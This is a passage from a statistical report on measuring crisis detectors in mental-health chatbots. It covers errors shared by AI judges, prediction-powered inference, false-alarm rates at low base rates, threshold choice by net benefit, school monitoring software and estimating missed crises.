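The best of the standard checks of fit identified the related pair of tests only 12% of the time, and it wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 65% of the time. Developers therefore can't rely on such checks to find out which raters share errors. They have to consider in advance whether the raters had the same training, saw the same instructions or come from the same family of models.

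More flexible models can allow for shared errors, and Keddie and colleagues recommend them even when researchers are unsure that any exist. But the result depends on which errors the researchers assume are shared. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed tests from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, they estimated one test's sensitivity at 61% assuming independent errors, 74% assuming some tests shared errors among uninfected patients, and 67% assuming they shared errors among infected patients as well. The usual versions of these models are difficult to implement. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a little-tested alternative, log-linear models. None of these models can find the 400 indirect crises in the example above, because nothing in anyone's answers sets them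 apart.

Adding more AI judges doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

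Kohli estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth from the average correlation between the judges' errors, which was 0.39:

effective judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = about 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best single member at 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and a weighted vote recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But crisis conversations are often ambiguous too, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that two AI judges of mental-health chats agreed with each other far more closely than with clinicians.

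Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The three clinicians who rated each VERA-MH conversation for Bentley and colleagues were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings, but they had the same employer and training, which could have led them to make the same mistakes too.

### Prediction-powered inference

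A developer can use an AI judge with unknown faults if experts check a random sample of its labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the method, usually shortened to PPI. The judge labels a very large set of conversations, the experts label a small one, and the difference between judge and experts on the small set corrects the result for the large one:

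estimated rate = judge's rate in the large set − (judge's rate − experts' rate) in the small set

Suppose the users of a mental-health chatbot are in crisis fairly often. An AI judge labels 50,000 conversations and marks 12.0% as crises. Experts and the judge both label another 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the same traffic.

| | Experts: crisis | Experts: no crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
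| Judge: crisis | 72 | 46 | 118 |
| Judge: no crisis | 8 | 874 | 882 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

In the small set, the judge's rate is 11.8% and the experts' is 8.0%, so the judge's rate is 3.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 3.8 points from the judge's 12.0% rate for all the traffic gives an estimate of 8.2%.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) refines PPI by choosing how much weight to give the judge. Ordinary PPI adds the full difference between the judge's rates in the two sets (0.2 points here) to the experts' 8.0%. PPI++ first multiplies that difference by a weight, about 0.59 for these figures. A poor judge gets a small weight and so has little influence on the result, which is essentially never less precise than an estimate from the experts' labels alone.

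| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Experts alone | 8.0% | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.2% | ±1.7 points |
| PPI | 8.2% | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 8.1% | ±1.2 points |

Using only the AI judge's labels gives the worst estimate but the smallest margin of error, because the margin reflects only chance variation and not the judge's errors. With PPI++, 1,000 expert labels provide about as much precision as 2,000 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software to calculate how many expert labels a study needs.

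*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that PPI requires the experts' sample to be random and the judge not to have learned from it. Both conditions are easy to break. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions until its answers match those 1,000 labels will make the judge look better on that sample than it is on the rest of the data, so tuning the judge requires separate labels.

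Random samples also contain few crises when the base rate is low. If 0.15% of conversations are crises, a random sample of 1,000 will include 1.5 on average and has a 22% chance of including none. With so few crises, the margin of error can be badly wrong. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that, for rare events with limited labels, confidence intervals from a related method contained the true value much less often than they should have. Developers therefore need something better than simple random sampling to estimate missed crises on a general-purpose chatbot.

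Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates how many crises the experts would have found if they had labelled everything. If the experts overlook crises that users express indirectly, the corrected rate will leave those out too.

### Which correction to use for an AI judge

Recent papers on AI judges differ on the best correction, mostly because they assume different kinds of expert labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the cases experts label are chosen at random. The example above shows the same pattern.

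*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prefers Rogan-Gladen because it still works if crises are more common in the expert-labelled set than in real traffic. Suppose the experts had labelled a test set that was half crises, and the judge's error rates were the same as before. The judge would mark 47.5% of that set as crises, 2.5 percentage points less than the experts, so PPI would raise the estimate for real traffic from 12.0% to 14.5%, moving it further from the truth. Rogan-Gladen would still give 8.2%.

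This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity on the test set as on real conversations, which a deliberately built test set often doesn't guarantee. The detector described earlier had about 94% sensitivity and 98% specificity on a test set of mostly easy cases, but about 75% and 91% on one with more difficult cases. If a judge with those scores marked 12% of real conversations, the corrected rate would be about 10% using the first pair and 4% using the second (calculated from unrounded scores). A developer with a random sample should use PPI++. Without one, it can use Rogan-Gladen, but the test cases need to resemble real conversations.

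Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide expert labels between crises and non-crises. For the judge above, the best split is about five non-crises for every crisis, because specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. The advice for measuring a detector's sensitivity is the reverse, because sensitivity depends only on the crises.

An AI judge sometimes adds no precision beyond what the human labels already provide. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Developers should compare the precision of the two estimates before paying for millions of AI labels.

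### Comparing two versions with the same judge

When a developer compares two versions of a chatbot, the judge's errors do not cancel out if the judge is more accurate for one version than the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the true share of acceptable replies is two percentage points higher for the new version. The judge correctly labels 90% of the old version's acceptable replies but only 87% of the new version's, and its specificity is 95% for both. As a result, the measured share is 0.25 points lower for the new version.

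For crisis replies, this could happen if the judge relied on stock phrases and the new chatbot asked about suicide in more natural language. The developer would need expert labels for replies from both versions to find out.

Correcting two versions' results with error rates measured on only one can make the comparison between them worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Because the correction divides by this score, a low score magnifies any error in the correction. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. In a comparison on those questions, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

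Fiedler recommends reporting this score for each model, with its margin of error, and checking whether the scores differ. A developer comparing crisis detectors or chatbots should do the same. They should also use separate expert labels for each one unless there is good evidence that the judge treats them alike.

### Reporting a range of results

When a developer can't measure label error rates well, it should show how the detector's estimated accuracy changes across plausible rates. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, a term unrelated to the sensitivity of a test.

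Suppose a detector flags 900 of 10,000 conversations from a mental-health chatbot. The labels mark 600 of the flagged conversations and 250 of the unflagged ones as crises, so the measured sensitivity is 71% and the measured PPV is 67%. Applying Rogan-Gladen separately to the two groups gives:

| Specificity of the labels | Detector's sensitivity | PPV if labels catch 90% of crises | PPV if labels catch 80% of crises |
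|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 74% | 83% |
| 99.5% | 74% | 74% | 83% |
| 99% | 79% | 74% | 83% |
| 98% | 90% | 73% | 83% |

If the labels miss crises at random, the detector's measured sensitivity doesn't change, because the labels remove the same share of its hits and misses. Sensitivity is biased only when the labels mark non-crises as crises. The error in the detector's measured positive predictive value (PPV) depends almost entirely on what share of crises the labels catch.

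The range should come from evidence where possible. An expert check of the labels gives a margin of error for each rate, and the results themselves rule out some values. Here the labels' specificity can't be much below 97.3%, since a lower value would mean more than 250 false crises among the 9,100 unflagged conversations. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such limits to improve a single estimate. They calculate a plausible range for the judge's errors from a small set of human labels and reject any solution outside it. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that also treated all the cases as one group. But if the range is wrong, the estimate will be biased.

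If nobody has checked the labels, the range around a corrected result has to be wide. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) corrected counts of security incidents that three language models had sorted into categories. The share of correct labels ranged from 93% in some categories to 13% in another. Nobody had measured it for one group of incidents, so they allowed for almost any value there. As a result, some categories could have ranked anywhere across ten or more positions, which is more honest than giving each a single rank.

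The developer should also add a scenario in which the detector and the labels miss the same crises. With a label specificity of 99% and a label sensitivity of 90%, the corrected figures imply about 843 crises, of which the detector found 664, or 79%. If both missed another 200, the detector's sensitivity would be 64%, and if they missed another 400, it would be 53%. The developer can't tell from the labels which figure is right, so it has to justify its choice with other evidence, such as interviews with users.

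No statistical correction can recover information that none of the raters had. If Joel was already in crisis when he asked for help with his Thursday shifts, clinicians and AI judges who read only that message would almost certainly all label it harmless. Every correction described here would then count the detector as correct for not flagging the message, and someone would have to ask Joel to discover the error.

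## Working out false alarms and choosing a threshold

Even a developer who has corrected for bad labels, and knows that its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, can't yet say how many of its flags will be false alarms. That also depends on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all users who are in crisis and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all users who are flagged by mistake.

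### One million users

At the 0.15% of weekly users that OpenAI estimated in October 2025, 1,500 users in every million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If those users are the target, the detector's week looks like this:

| | Planning or intent | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

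Only 12% of the flags are true positives. On a test set in which half the users showed planning or intent, the same detector would have a PPV of 99%. Publishing that figure would badly mislead anyone planning to act on the flags.

A flag is still informative because it raises the probability from 0.15% to 12%, about 80-fold. The likelihood ratio is 90, close to the 99 that Fanshawe and Fazel considered unrealistic for forecasting suicide, though recognizing a crisis is easier.

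With a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and the PPV would rise to 57%. For half the flags to be real, the specificity has to be about 99.865%, or one false alarm for every 740 users outside the target group. Other targets that OpenAI measured are rarer and need even higher specificity (the sensitivity is 90% throughout):

| Target | OpenAI's estimate | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% | Specificity for half the flags to be real |
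|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent, weekly users | 0.15% | 12% | 57% | 99.865% |
| Possible psychosis or mania, weekly users | 0.07% | 6% | 39% | 99.937% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, messages | 0.05% | 4% | 31% | 99.955% |

OpenAI's figures are themselves a detector's estimates, and the company says they are initial and may change materially as its methods improve. The Rogan-Gladen correction shows that false positives could make up most of a rate as low as 0.15%. If the true rate were 0.05% of users, the PPV in the first example would be 4% instead of 12%. If OpenAI's system had missed half the cases and the true rate were 0.3%, the PPV would be 21%. Developers should calculate the PPV for a range of base rates, and for their own users. The same detector would have a PPV of 83% on a mental-health app where 5% of users were in crisis.

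Ordinary test sets are too small to establish specificity this high. A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.4%, and then only about a quarter of its flags would be real. To show that at least half its flags would be real at OpenAI's base rate, it would need to raise no false alarms in about 2,800 harmless conversations. Once the detector is running, it's easier to have clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations. If they read 400 and find that 12% show planning or intent, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

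### What a lower threshold costs

A developer can't choose sensitivity and specificity separately. Lowering the threshold catches more crises and raises more false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. Here is an invented detector at four thresholds, again with a million users and a base rate of 0.15%:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV |
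|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Very high | 45% | 99.99% | 675 | 825 | 100 | 87% |

PPV is an average over all the flags, so it understates how many false alarms come with each extra hit gained by lowering the threshold. At the low threshold, there are 34 false alarms for each hit. But moving from the medium threshold to the low one finds only 105 more people and adds 39,940 false alarms, or 380 for each extra person found. Moving from high to medium adds about 30 for each extra person. Whether 30 or 380 is too many depends on what happens to the people the detector flags by mistake.

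### The dispute over low PPVs

Psychiatrists have argued about false alarms in suicide prediction for decades. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) revisits a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. According to the paper, every later prospective study found something similar. It concludes that risk assessment can't be a practical basis for interventions to reduce suicide, and that services should try to give all patients an adequate standard of care.

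According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025), the low positive predictive values of suicide risk assessments led health authorities in England, Australia and New Zealand to advise clinicians against using them to predict suicide. But English guidance still expects treatment plans to include a "risk formulation", which clinicians base on much the same information.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel answer that PPV depends on the cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on what follows a flag. A model might be accurate enough to decide who gets a phone call but not who goes into hospital. The cut-off can even differ between patients with the same score, since a clinician might require a higher risk before admitting someone with plenty of support at home. They concede that a low PPV can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts because so many are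 false.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, simulated a US health system that assesses every flagged patient in person and then offers either follow-up telephone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good health.

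| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Annual health-care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The calls could therefore be worth their cost even if 124 of every 125 flagged patients would never have made an attempt. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already accept similar odds when treating other conditions. US guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients whose annual risk of stroke is between 0.6% and 2%. The suicide models Ross and colleagues looked at had PPVs of 2% to 6% for attempts, above the 0.8% that the calls require.

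The assumed benefit is the weak point because most evidence for the two treatments comes from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues had no trials in patients identified by a computer. If the calls worked half as well, the required PPV would double to 1.6%. The simulation also includes the cost of staff and treatment for each false positive but leaves out harms such as stigma, because no primary care data on them existed.

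Nielssen and colleagues make a good case against using a weak prediction to decide who gets help. A weak prediction may still be useful for offering something extra, which is what most chatbot flags do. However, a chatbot developer can't compare its 12% with the 0.8% that Ross and colleagues require, because the 0.8% concerns attempts in the coming year and the 12% concerns what users wrote this week.

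### Net benefit

Developers can make the trade-off explicit with a measure called net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a wine importer's profit. Hits are the income, false alarms are the expenditure, and an exchange rate converts one into the other:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

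The exchange rate, w, comes from the lowest probability at which acting would be worthwhile. Vickers and colleagues call this the threshold probability, but "break-even probability" avoids confusion with the detector's own threshold. Their example is a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's break-even probability is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, so w is 1/9. This means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

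In their example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Its net benefit is 0.40 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 × 1/9, or 0.03. That is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men without any needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone or on no one has a net benefit of zero, so this doctor should use the test even though it misses 60% of the cancers.

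The break-even probability should be based on the benefits and harms of acting. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. A patient needs at least a 10% risk of a heart attack for the drug to be worth taking, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, a 5% risk would be enough. By the same reasoning, the less an alert helps people in crisis, the more certain a developer should be before sending one.

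### A threshold for each action

A gentler reply, a helpline banner, a human review and an alert to a relative differ greatly in how much they harm a user flagged by mistake. The next table gives the net benefit of each response for the invented detector, as the equivalent number of hits per million users with no false alarms. The break-even probabilities are also invented.

| Action | Break-even probability | Low threshold | Medium | High | Very high |
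|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply that asks how the user is | 1 in 500 | **1,355** | 1,330 | 1,048 | 675 |
| Helpline banner | 1 in 50 | 436 | **1,146** | 1,030 | 673 |
| Human review | 1 in 10 | −4,092 | 241 | **939** | 664 |
| Alert to a relative, without review | 1 in 2 | −48,470 | −8,635 | 51 | **575** |

For the banner at the medium threshold, the calculation is 1,350 − 9,985 × 1/49, or about 1,146. A negative result would mean that taking no action is better. Each action works best at a different threshold, so a developer who sets one threshold for everything will either check in with too few people or alarm too many relatives.

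The measure should also include the option of acting on every user. If the break-even probability for an action is below the base rate, which is 0.15% here, acting on every user beats acting on none. A permanent helpline link in the app's menu probably meets this condition, because hardly anyone minds it. The developer then has to ask whether detecting users in crisis improves enough on showing everyone the link to justify the detector.

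Reasonable people will disagree about the break-even probabilities, and it is users who get the false alarms. It would be better to ask users, including people who have been suicidal, what probabilities they would choose, and to publish the net benefit across the range of their answers. In this example, the medium threshold is best for the banner at any break-even probability from about 0.3% to 3%, so people could differ tenfold about how annoying a banner is and still agree on the threshold.

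### Trusted Contact and two-stage review

A second check can make a drastic action acceptable while missing fewer real cases than a higher threshold would. OpenAI uses one for Trusted Contact, which it launched in May 2026. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the case may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes nothing else from the chat.

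OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for either stage, so the following figures are assumptions. Let the first stage be the medium threshold, which flags 1,350 real cases and 9,985 others among a million users. Reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases. The result then depends heavily on how well they dismiss the false ones:

| Share of false flags that reviewers dismiss | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
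|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,215 | 100 | 92% |
| 95% | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| 80% | 1,215 | 1,997 | 38% |

The whole system has a sensitivity of 81% (90% of 90%), nearly twice that of the very high threshold without reviewers. But the bottom row may be more realistic than the top one, because the only harmless conversations reviewers see are those the detector wrongly flagged. People will often misjudge these too, such as a first-person story about someone who would rather not wake up. To estimate the reviewers' accuracy, a developer has to test them on conversations that the first stage flagged.

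At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing 11,335 flags takes about 1,900 hours a week. If each reviewer can read for 30 hours a week, that requires 63 reviewers for every million users, and more if flags cluster at night and each needs an answer within the hour.

A developer that can't afford them may find fewer people by using a more sensitive detector. Twenty reviewers can read 3,600 conversations a week. At the medium threshold they would get through less than a third of the flags and, if they took them in random order, see about 430 of the 1,350 real cases. At the high threshold the detector raises only about 2,050 flags, of which 1,050 are real, and the reviewers could read them all. (They could also take the highest scores first, but that amounts to raising the threshold.)

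The same arithmetic suggests that OpenAI flags far fewer conversations than this example does. NPR calculates from the company's estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had a trusted contact, a first stage as loose as the medium threshold would need roughly 420 reviewers, too many to be a small team. So either very few people have signed up or the first stage flags only much clearer danger. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers, and the NPR reporter, who uses ChatGPT, had never received a prompt to sign up. People who expect to need a trusted contact are probably more likely to sign up, which would raise the base rate and therefore the PPV.

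Human review protects the relative from most false alarms, but it does not protect the user. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact before any conversation goes to the reviewers. This warning is honest and gives the user a chance to contact the relative first. But all 9,985 people flagged by mistake in this example would receive it, including those a reviewer clears half an hour later.

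### False alarms from school monitoring

American schools already use crisis-detection software on a large scale. Programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and alert school staff and sometimes the police.

The companies rarely release their false-alarm rates. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports figures obtained through a public records request to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health".

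That gives a PPV of a little over a third, much better than the 12% in the chatbot example. But the officials were judging all kinds of alert, including suspected nudity, and nobody checked whether the students whose alerts they dismissed were in fact well. Even a modest number of alerts was hard for staff to handle. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in December 2023 that Gaggle had sent nearly 190 in the few weeks since its launch, many of them outside school hours, and that staff without enough training felt overwhelmed.

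False alarms probably affect some students more than others. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, from an investigation by the Associated Press and the *Seattle Times*, reports that Gaggle flagged about 10% of students in the Vancouver, Washington, district in a year, but about one in four at its arts school. Staff at the arts school called in one girl over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may also write more about real distress, so the difference doesn't prove that the software mistakes fiction for danger. Still, chatbot developers should check the false-alarm rate among people who write fiction.

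How much harm an alert did depended mostly on the adults who received it. A school counsellor in Vancouver welcomed even the less serious alerts because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her mother says she spent the night in a cell. State law required the school to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended, which is probably true, but the alert still led to the girl's arrest. A developer choosing a threshold has to consider what recipients will actually do with an alert, and laws or school policies can change that even if the detector stays the same.

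Correct alerts can do harm too. Officers in Polk County, Florida, said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Lurye doesn't say how many of those children were in danger, but quotes a lawyer who says that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. Newsday, summarising the AP and *Seattle Times* investigation, reports that a self-harm alert in Durham, North Carolina, led to a student's family learning that the student was LGBTQ+. Another student raised concerns about losing trust in teachers, and the school board dropped the software. Net benefit counts every correct alert as a gain, so a developer has to raise the break-even probability if the action sometimes harms the people it is meant to help.

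Keeping records of flags also creates a privacy risk, even when the flags are correct. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, some describing suicide attempts, because Gaggle stored its screenshots without a password. The company had left them open so that emergency contacts could respond quickly at night, and it now restricts access after 72 hours. A chatbot company with a queue of flagged conversations faces a similar choice between speed and privacy.

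The benefits are much harder to establish. Lawrence officials say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the company designed the measure itself. Newsday reported in 2025 that no independent study had shown that monitoring lowers student suicide rates, and that a 2023 review by the research institute RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

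Students who want to know more have had to go to court. Nine current and former Lawrence students are suing the district over its monitoring, and during the case the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a judge ordered the district to hand over records about the switch and pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

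Unlike chatbot users, students often can't refuse monitoring and may not know about it. Some adults want somebody to be told. NPR reports that people who had been suicidal, in focus groups run by psychologist Ursula Whiteside's organisation, wanted to be able to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they may feel like a burden, as Joel does. He might easily ignore a banner but find it unbearable if his sister were alerted.

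### Weighing false alarms against misses

The choice of threshold should depend on how often an intervention prevents harm, as well as on how much worse a death is than a needless alert. Detecting a crisis doesn't necessarily save a life, and most people whose crisis is missed don't die. Suppose that alerting a relative prevents a suicide attempt for one in every 100 people in crisis. For every million users, moving from the medium threshold to the low one without human review would then prevent about one attempt, while 39,940 more families would be told in error that somebody they love might be suicidal. If the system showed the user a banner instead, even a much smaller benefit could justify those false alarms, since each would cause only a few seconds of irritation.

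False alarms can also cause misses if, as Farinhas and colleagues feared, they make people less willing to disclose. The low threshold detects 97% of users in crisis and the medium one 90%, assuming users keep writing as before. If just over 7% of the people in crisis stopped disclosing because of the extra alarms, the low threshold would detect fewer people than the medium one. The Durham student's concern about trust makes this plausible, but one student's view isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect. The effect is likely to be smaller if an alarm leads to a gentle question than if it leads to a message to the user's family.

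A developer could compare the break-even probabilities above with a detector's estimate of how likely Joel is to be in crisis. If the estimate is 0.3% after his first message about the shifts, the chatbot can ask how he is. If it rises to 5% after his message about his sister having an easier year, that is enough to justify a banner but not a human review, and the chatbot has good reason to ask directly about suicide. In the real conversation, the chatbot asked two messages later, and his answer would have justified a human review. Asking earlier would have done almost no harm if he had only been tired, but the chatbot should not have treated a "no" as conclusive, because a denial is weak evidence.

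## Estimating missed cases in real conversations

A developer that reads only flagged conversations can count false alarms but will never find a missed crisis. Joel's first message, about his Thursday shifts, would probably score too low for anyone to review. The developer's records would show no misses and a sensitivity of 100%, however poor the detector was.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the more reliable check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only people who test positive makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

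### When only some negatives get a check

Checking a few of the negatives isn't enough if the developer then treats them like the positives. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
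|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers that the scan caught and 50 that it missed, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

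This correction assumes that the 40 patients are typical of everyone with a normal scan. They may not be, since doctors might have ordered their biopsies because of other symptoms. A chatbot company has the same problem if it reviews unflagged conversations only when a user complains.

The corrected figure also depends on very few people. The sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

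Regularly reading transcripts doesn't provide a miss rate by itself. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health Voice and Chatbot*, a study by the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers reviewed anonymised transcripts twice a week for failures of risk detection. The reviews helped improve the chatbot, but the researchers did not measure its false-positive or false-negative rates.

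### A random sample and the rule of three

Clinicians can estimate missed cases by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Suppose a mental-health chatbot has one million conversations in a month. The detector flags 12,000, and review suggests that 4,800 of these are real crises. Clinicians then read a random 1,000 of the other 988,000 and find no crises.

There could still be thousands of misses. If a share p of the unflagged conversations are missed crises, the chance that 1,000 random ones contain none is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A higher rate would have made an empty sample unlikely, so 0.3% is a reasonable upper limit. The same calculation gives a shortcut for any sample of more than about 30, which statisticians call the rule of three:

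upper 95% limit when a sample of n contains no cases = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. (A two-sided 95% interval, the more usual kind, has an upper limit of about 3.7 / n.)

Here the limit of 0.3% allows for about 2,960 misses among the 988,000 unflagged conversations. The detector's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 4,800 / (4,800 + 2,960), or 62%. Finding no crises in a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations is consistent with an excellent detector, but also with one that misses more than a third of crises.

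The rule also assumes that clinicians recognise every crisis they read. Users probably express crises less directly in the unflagged conversations, so clinicians may overlook some. If they overlook a third, the limit rises to about 4,450 misses and sensitivity could be as low as 52%.

### Reading more conversations near the threshold

When a detector gives each conversation a score, the conversations just below the flagging threshold should be more likely to contain missed crises than those with lower scores. The developer can use stratified sampling, which means reading a larger share of the conversations near the threshold and then weighting the results to match the true mix.

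Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations have scores just below the threshold. Clinicians read 500 of those and 2,000 of the others:

| Unflagged conversations | Number | Read | Misses found | Weight of each one read | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 500 | 5 | 40 | 200 | 420 |
| All others | 968,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 484 | 0 | 1,450 |

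The weight of each conversation read is the number of conversations it represents. Without weights, five misses in 2,500 conversations would give a rate of 0.2%, or nearly 2,000 misses in total. Each of the five has a weight of 40, so the weighted estimate is 5 × 40 = 200 misses.

The best estimate of sensitivity is now 4,800 / 5,000, or 96%. The lower bound is about 74% if we count the 1,450 misses that could still exist among the other conversations, and about 72% if the number of misses near the threshold is also at its upper limit.

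The floor rose from 62% to 74% only because clinicians read more conversations. A random sample of 2,500 would have put it at 80% if the sample contained no missed cases. But that sample would probably have included none of the roughly 200 misses near the threshold, so the developer would have learned nothing about them. Targeted reading found five, enough for a rough estimate, and gave the developer real examples to study.

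To raise the floor much further, clinicians have to read more of the low-scoring conversations. If they read 10,000 of them and found no crisis, the floor would be about 91%. If they read 2,000 and found one crisis, that conversation would count as 484 misses and lower the estimated sensitivity from 96% to 88%.

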